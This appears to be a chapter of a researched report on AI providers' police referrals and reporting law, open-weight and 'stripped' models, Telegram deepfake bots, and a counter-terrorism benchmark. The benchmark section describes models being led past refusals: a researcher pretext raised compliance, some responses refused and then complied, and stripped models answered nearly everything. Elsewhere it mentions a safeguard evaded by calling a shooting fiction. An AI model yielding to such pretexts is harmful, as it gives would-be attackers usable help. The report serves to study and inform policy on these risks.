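### What the published counts leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same October announcement. The company has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every six million. OpenAI did not break the figure down, and Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

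The other counts that OpenAI publishes measure different things:

| What OpenAI counted | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests for account details but not chats | 224 | 620 |
| Government requests for the content of chats | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests from governments | 10 | 28 |

In these cases a government asked OpenAI for data, whereas in a referral OpenAI initiates contact with the police. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company disclosed data in only one of the ten emergency cases in the second half of 2025, so an official's claim of an emergency does not automatically lead OpenAI to disclose a user's data.

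Anthropic's numbers are smaller and less official. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two conversations that the company voluntarily reported to police within six weeks. In one, a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for either decision.

Knowing what the police found, especially in the least alarming cases OpenAI reported, would help show whether its threshold is right. The total of 200 doesn't show that. If a tenth of the people in the least alarming cases had a weapon and a plan, the threshold would be too high, because there would probably be more people like them just below it. If none did, OpenAI could raise it with little risk.

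OpenAI could also count the people its reviewers considered reporting but did not, and who were later charged with a violent crime. Van Rootselaar's case is public only because eight people died. Both counts would require police to send information back to OpenAI, and privacy law may limit what they can share. OpenAI could publish the totals without naming anyone.

### What the law requires

American law allows but does not require providers to report emergencies. De Mello Barreto explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally restricts companies from disclosing users' communications, with an exception when they reasonably believe someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

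This protection may not cover chatbots. Corley found in December that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, the part of that law that deals with stored messages, applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether to seal court documents. If other courts went further and held that the Act does not apply, users would lose one of their legal protections against disclosure, and providers would lose a reason to refuse it.

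American companies must report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews the reports and passes them to the police, as OpenAI explains. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Some concern the same user or picture, so this isn't a count of offenders. There were still hundreds of times more of these reports than violence referrals, partly because a reviewer can usually recognise illegal material from the file itself, without having to predict what someone will do.

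In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to inform the authorities promptly when it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen in future. The Act doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so on paper a European duty could arise before OpenAI's own test was met. It is unsettled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content, although a saved chat looks much like any other stored file and OpenAI's Irish company already publishes a yearly report under the Act (*Transparency Report 2025*).

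| Law | Must the provider look? | Must it report what it finds? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, danger to life | No | No, but it may |
| United States, child abuse material | No | Yes, to NCMEC |
| EU Digital Services Act | No general duty | Yes, if the service counts as hosting and it suspects a crime threatening life or safety |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | Disputed | It must refer the user to a crisis service, but not necessarily to the police |

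American lawmakers have a constitutional reason to require reporting but not searching. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. If a law forced a company to search its users' chats, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government and reject any evidence it found. De Mello Barreto quotes an appeals court that upheld the child-abuse rule because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

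A company that must report whatever it finds has an incentive to avoid the duty by not looking, or by building a service it can't read. A law on violent chats modelled on the child-abuse rule could leave the most careful providers with the most work and the greatest legal risk.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the bill covers chatbots as well as social media and would create a new regulator. It had not become law by August, when the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* record showed it at second reading.

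Two of the bill's provisions are relevant to cases like Van Rootselaar's. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and refer the user to a suitable crisis service. Companies such as OpenAI would also have to tell the regulator what criteria, if any, they use for reporting people to the police, but the bill would not set a threshold for reporting.

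British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the law could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Civil-liberties groups think monitoring already goes too far. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal charity, argues in an Epoch Times article that a company can't interrupt every dangerous chat without scanning all the harmless ones. He expects this to deter people from asking about terrorism, crime or their own mental health. He also thinks penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will lead companies to report doubtful cases to protect themselves, which could give police private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

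The law firm Osler reads the bill as imposing no duty to search proactively (*Bill C-34 at a glance*, 2026). Neilson's practical point still holds, because software has to read a message to respond to it. But the large providers already scan chats for signs of violence, so the bill would change scanning less than he suggests. His argument about penalties is stronger, because a company faces a fine for doing too little and none for needlessly sending someone to a crisis service.

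Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) statement, which the minister tabled in October, lists freedom of expression, liberty and protection against unreasonable searches among the protected rights the bill affects. The statement is meant to inform debate and is not a ruling that the bill is constitutional.

### Whether providers should have a duty to report

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence for keeping what it knew from the police. Their case is stronger because OpenAI had already done most of what privacy advocates object to. Its software had scanned the chats, and its employees had read them and judged them serious enough to close the account. After that, withholding the chats from the police did little for Van Rootselaar's privacy and left the town unprotected. The families can also argue that OpenAI's own product, unlike a diary, answered her and reportedly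 encouraged her.

Civil-liberties advocates would answer that a police visit is far more serious than losing a chatbot account. A company can ban someone on weak evidence because the person loses so little. Police can search a home, take a phone or detain someone, and a record of the visit may last for years. People in countries that prosecute dissidents have even more to fear from a general duty to report, because the government there defines the crime. A provider that builds a quick channel for Canadian police will have to explain to other governments why they can't have one.

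Both sides have a point, and a narrow legal duty could address many of their concerns. When a provider bans someone for apparently planning violence against people, the law could require a second review with outside experts, and a report to the police if that review finds a real risk. This would require no new scanning and would not affect the vast majority of users, whose accounts no reviewer has looked at. It would have covered the June 2025 account. Some reports would still be wrong, so the law would need to limit how long police could keep reports and what else they could use them for.

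Such a duty might tempt providers to ban fewer people. The law could reduce that temptation by protecting companies that review a case honestly but get it wrong, while still letting people sue those that ignore clear warnings. The plaintiffs might reasonably object that OpenAI would then claim to have reviewed Van Rootselaar's case honestly. A court can test that claim only if the company has kept the chats and the reviewers' notes.

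### A central register

A banned user can move to another provider that doesn't know about the ban. De Mello Barreto therefore sees a need for central reporting, so that one developer can warn the rest about what it discovers. The Responsible AI Collaborative collects press reports of AI incidents in its AI Incident Database, but foiled plots and quiet bans seldom reach the press.

California's bill SB 1047 would have required AI developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would not have required developers to monitor their users.

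A register of incidents could record that someone had got round a safeguard by calling a mass shooting fiction, without naming them. Other providers could then test their own models for the same weakness. A register of people could do more to stop a particular attacker, but a wrong entry about an innocent person might spread from one provider to the next, as a wrong signal can in Lantern. Neither register would have led to Van Rootselaar's second account, because she opened it with the company that had banned her.

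De Mello Barreto also considers a duty to keep records, modelled on the American law that makes banks record transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Chats reveal far more about a person than bank transfers, so courts might demand stronger limits for AI. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting searches to specific catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons, deleting the data after a fixed period, having an independent board check for abuses, and allowing people to sue if someone misuses their data.

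A system with such tight limits would be easier to defend in court, but it would probably have missed a teenager writing about guns. Extending it to ordinary violence would flag many more attackers, along with novelists and frightened relatives who write about the same things.

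## Models that leave no provider records

A provider can review a user, ban them or report them to the police only if their requests reach its computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it at home without an internet connection, and then no company receives the requests.

Suppose the person who made the picture of the burning station had run the model on their own computer. No classifier would have scored the request, and there would have been no account to ban. If a group member later reported the picture, no provider could search its output log for a match. The only record would be on that computer. Police who seized it might find a saved chat history, or a picture file with the prompt still in it, but they would first need some other reason to suspect the owner.

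### When somebody still has a record

Some open-weight models are too large for an individual's hardware, as *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Most people who want a model of that size have to use a hosting company, which can keep logs, run classifiers and close accounts just as OpenAI can.

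The host may choose not to do any of this. Hadley wants hosts to check customers who run models without safeguards on a large scale. He also worries that someone could offer such a model from a country with permissive laws. That service might keep full records and never share them.

Resellers pass other people's requests to a commercial model through one account, which may be stolen. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, Storm-2139, that used leaked customer credentials to get into AI services and sold access to others, along with instructions for making fake sexual images of celebrities. One tip emailed to Microsoft's lawyers described an intermediary server with more than 3,500 users.

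When a reseller sells access through leaked credentials, the provider logs the buyers' requests under the customer whose credentials leaked. Closing that customer's account cuts off everyone buying access through it until the reseller finds another account.

| Where the model runs | Who can record the requests | What a ban would reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own computer | Only the user | Nothing |
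| A hosting company's servers | The host | The user's account with the host |
| A commercial provider, through a reseller | The provider and the reseller | The account that the reseller uses |
| Behind a Telegram bot | Telegram, the bot's operator and any service that the bot relies on | The bot, or its operator's account with that service |

### An image bot in South Korea

The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram 'Sex Exploitation Material Exchange Room' Operator in 30s Arrested* reports on a man accused of making 128 fake sexual videos of 24 people, including coworkers and acquaintances. He used an AI bot on Telegram that put their faces on other women's bodies. He also ran a Telegram room with about 100 participants, where he allegedly shared three of the videos and 151 items of child sexual abuse material.

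Police arrested the user and sent the case to prosecutors. They had found him and the closed group, but his arrest did not by itself stop the bot, whose operator could keep serving other customers.

The bot itself is a poor target too, according to Jarvis in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*. He reviewed such bots in June 2026 for CIR, an organisation that investigates online abuse. The bot provides only a menu, a credit balance and a place to upload a photo. The payment systems, backup websites and image generator are usually somewhere else. Many bots had numbers such as 34, 35 and 36 in their names, which suggests that operators replace each one that Telegram removes. British internet users could not open many of the linked websites without a VPN to route their connection through another country, but the bots still worked.

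Some operators probably have no model of their own and forward each photo to a larger service. Jarvis considers this plausible but doesn't claim it for every bot. Where operators do this, the larger service is the best place to intervene, because closing one account there could disable several bots at once. If the operator runs an open-weight model on a private server, there is no such service.

Microsoft traced the Storm-2139 network back to the people who developed its tools. Its lawsuit, filed in December 2024, let it seize a website that the network depended on, and it later named four developers. Microsoft could investigate because the network was using its own service.

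South Korean police have also made progress by getting Telegram to cooperate. In September 2024 Telegram removed 25 videos at the Korean regulator's request, according to DW's *South Korea* (2024). By March 2025 it was reportedly complying with over 90% of police inquiries, and information it provided had led to the arrest of a key operator of a group chat with 234 victims (The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (2025)).

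*Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) reports that police caught 3,557 people for online sexual offences in the year to October 2025, with deepfakes the largest category. Teenagers drove much of the rise in AI-made material. They are more likely to be a bot's customers than to own the generator behind it.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can alter it. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

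Tech Against Terrorism built its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure how much help models give to would-be attackers. The first run, published in July 2026, covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two were "stripped" models, which are open-weight models whose safety training somebody has removed.

The researchers asked each question once, with no follow-up. They worded requests in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no reason, or as a researcher. They then graded each response on two things:

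- **Willingness:** whether the model refused, complied, or gave a warning and then supplied the content anyway.
- **Uplift:** whether the response gave more help than a competent person could get from web searches in a similar time. The researchers ran those searches with an AI agent for comparison.

Models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses opened with a refusal but then provided the content. Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42% for the same technical request. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

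The benchmark found that about a third of the responses gave usable help. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. Some accounts mistakenly say that a third of the models, rather than the responses, gave usable help, perhaps because nine is a third of 27.

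The size of the test is also a source of confusion. Tech Against Terrorism's press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), mentions almost 2,500 prompts, but according to Hadley, who directs the benchmark, this is the total number of graded responses from all 27 models, or about 90 per model.

The stripped models raise the overall share of useful responses only a little. Even if everything they supplied was useful, leaving them out would lower the share from a third to about 28%, assuming every model answered the same number of questions. Ordinary models are therefore a serious problem too. Whether an unaltered model was open-weight did not determine how safe it was. Falcon3, which anyone can download, ranked among the safest, along with Claude.

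A larger run in October tested more than 130 models. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 with its safety training and about 3 after somebody removed that training. This is a better comparison than the July averages because both scores come from the same model.

The headline result that three in five models failed is harder to interpret. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is sensible for bomb instructions, but a model could refuse hundreds of requests and still fail. The share also depends on how many stripped models the researchers included, since those failed every test.

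A score of three shows that Llama 3.1 8B will try to answer almost any request once its safety training is removed, but not that its answers are accurate enough to help someone build a bomb. They may not be, because it is a small model from 2024 and removing safety training can make a model less capable.

### How capable these models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

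Those figures mostly concern models too large for a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models overall from six to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

A delay of a year hardly matters for most propaganda. The tools of early 2024 were already good enough to make the SpongeBob *nasheed* videos, and a poster of a masked rider doesn't require a model with advanced reasoning. Small models can also easily translate a sermon between major languages, although they may do worse with less common ones.

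Realistic video is a partial exception. The nihilistic communities that Graphika studied relied on OpenAI's Sora, which suggests they wanted better or easier video than they could make at home. Attack planners may also gain more from a stronger model, because a mistake in a technical answer can ruin the plan.

### Watermarks in the weights

The text watermarks that Google and OpenAI use belong to the software that picks each word, so they don't automatically come with a downloaded model. A developer can instead try to train a watermark into the model itself:

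1. A watermarked model writes a large amount of text, favouring the "green" tokens chosen with a secret key.
2. The developer trains the open-weight model to imitate that text.
3. The open-weight model learns to favour the same tokens, even though it never receives the key. The developer's detector can then recognise its text, whoever runs it.

In experiments, further training on ordinary text has largely erased this tendency, because ordinary text doesn't favour the green tokens. An insurance company could remove the mark by accident while training the model to answer questions about its policies. Developers can build similar marks into image generators, but further training can remove those too.

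Even if a watermark survived, it would identify only the model, and nobody could look up which of the people who downloaded the model made a particular picture.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves the knowledge in it. If a developer instead removes bomb-making manuals from the training data, the model can't simply repeat them, even after someone strips its safeguards. Filtering the data is therefore the more promising defence for a model that nobody can monitor, although a user could still supply the missing documents, and a model trained on chemistry may still produce some of their contents.

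Filtering training data offers little protection against propaganda, because a developer can't remove lions, flags and the Arabic language from a model without making it useless to everyone else. Filtering offers some protection against fake nude pictures. A generator trained without nude pictures will be bad at drawing nudity, but somebody can train it further on them.

Hadley hopes for models whose refusals can't be removed without destroying the abilities that make them useful. He says no developer of open-weight models has convincingly demonstrated this in public. He also wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. This is reasonable because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

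### Duties on the sites that distribute models

According to the American public radio station WYSU (2026), Hugging Face, the largest library of open-weight models, listed over 6,000 models that people had stripped of their safeguards with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminals' use of AI, found more than 11,000 uncensored models by tracing how models derive from one another. Tech Against Terrorism counted over 29,000 repositories that advertised uncensored or unprotected models in September 2026. These counts use different definitions, and one model may appear in several repositories.

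Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for hacking, but removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that it was designed for hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October the site took down one model that had its safeguards removed and was marketed for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently.

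The developer of a tool that removes safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Many people probably want models without safeguards for fiction, research or privacy, but a site can refuse to distribute a model that its maker advertises for crime without banning the rest. Determined criminals could get a copy elsewhere, but fewer casual users would come across one.

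Hugging Face already makes users accept conditions before downloading some models. A site could go further and record who downloads the most capable stripped models. Police would then have a list of mostly hobbyists and researchers, but no evidence of what anyone had done with a model. App stores can remove phone apps that advertise fake nudes, but people can install desktop software without an app store.

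### What group members reveal

When no provider has a record, conversations inside closed groups may be the best evidence of which tools people use. Neves reports that Islamic State supporters on Rocket.Chat discussed "dark" language models and asked for advice on using them. He also found people in nihilistic Telegram channels selling AI tools for harassment and other crimes. Some of these tools had built-in anonymity features.

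The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* describes an analysis by the organisation AI Forensics of nearly 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels. The word "bot" appeared 16,232 times, and bots that make fake nudes were among the most sought-after services. Investigators can use such messages to find a bot and its backup sites. People who run a model at home leave this kind of evidence only if they talk about it.

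### Whether monitoring drives people to local models

OpenAI's more flexible rule for police referrals gives a careful attacker a reason to leave ChatGPT. Some people seem to be looking for alternatives, including the Islamic State supporters on Rocket.Chat. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. In South Korea, offenders moved to other encrypted apps after Telegram began helping the police. That is evidence that enforcement can make people switch messaging apps, but the offenders didn't necessarily start running their own models.

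Most known extremists have stayed with hosted services. The Boko Haram units paid for subscriptions to commercial chatbots, and Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her. Neves found "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority, sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The October benchmark report found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

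These cases probably understate the use of local models, because investigators often learn about AI use from a provider's records. The number of stripped models is growing, but that doesn't show who downloads them or whether those people used to rely on ChatGPT.

Hadley argues that a stripped model on private hardware is close to an ideal terrorist technology because it is cheap, simple and hard to detect. It is certainly hard to detect, but a chatbot on a phone is simpler to use, and many plotters have accepted the risk of using one. Stricter monitoring has probably moved only a minority of plotters to private models so far. There is no known evidence of a shift as large as the one that would make the flexible referral rule backfire in the earlier example.

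Researchers could test this by counting requests for local models in the groups they already follow, before and after OpenAI changed its referral rule. They could also check what the communities that used Sora to make tributes to mass shooters switched to after it closed. If the communities switched to another company's generator, that company could still monitor them, but if they switched to models on their own computers, researchers could see what they were making only in the groups where they post.
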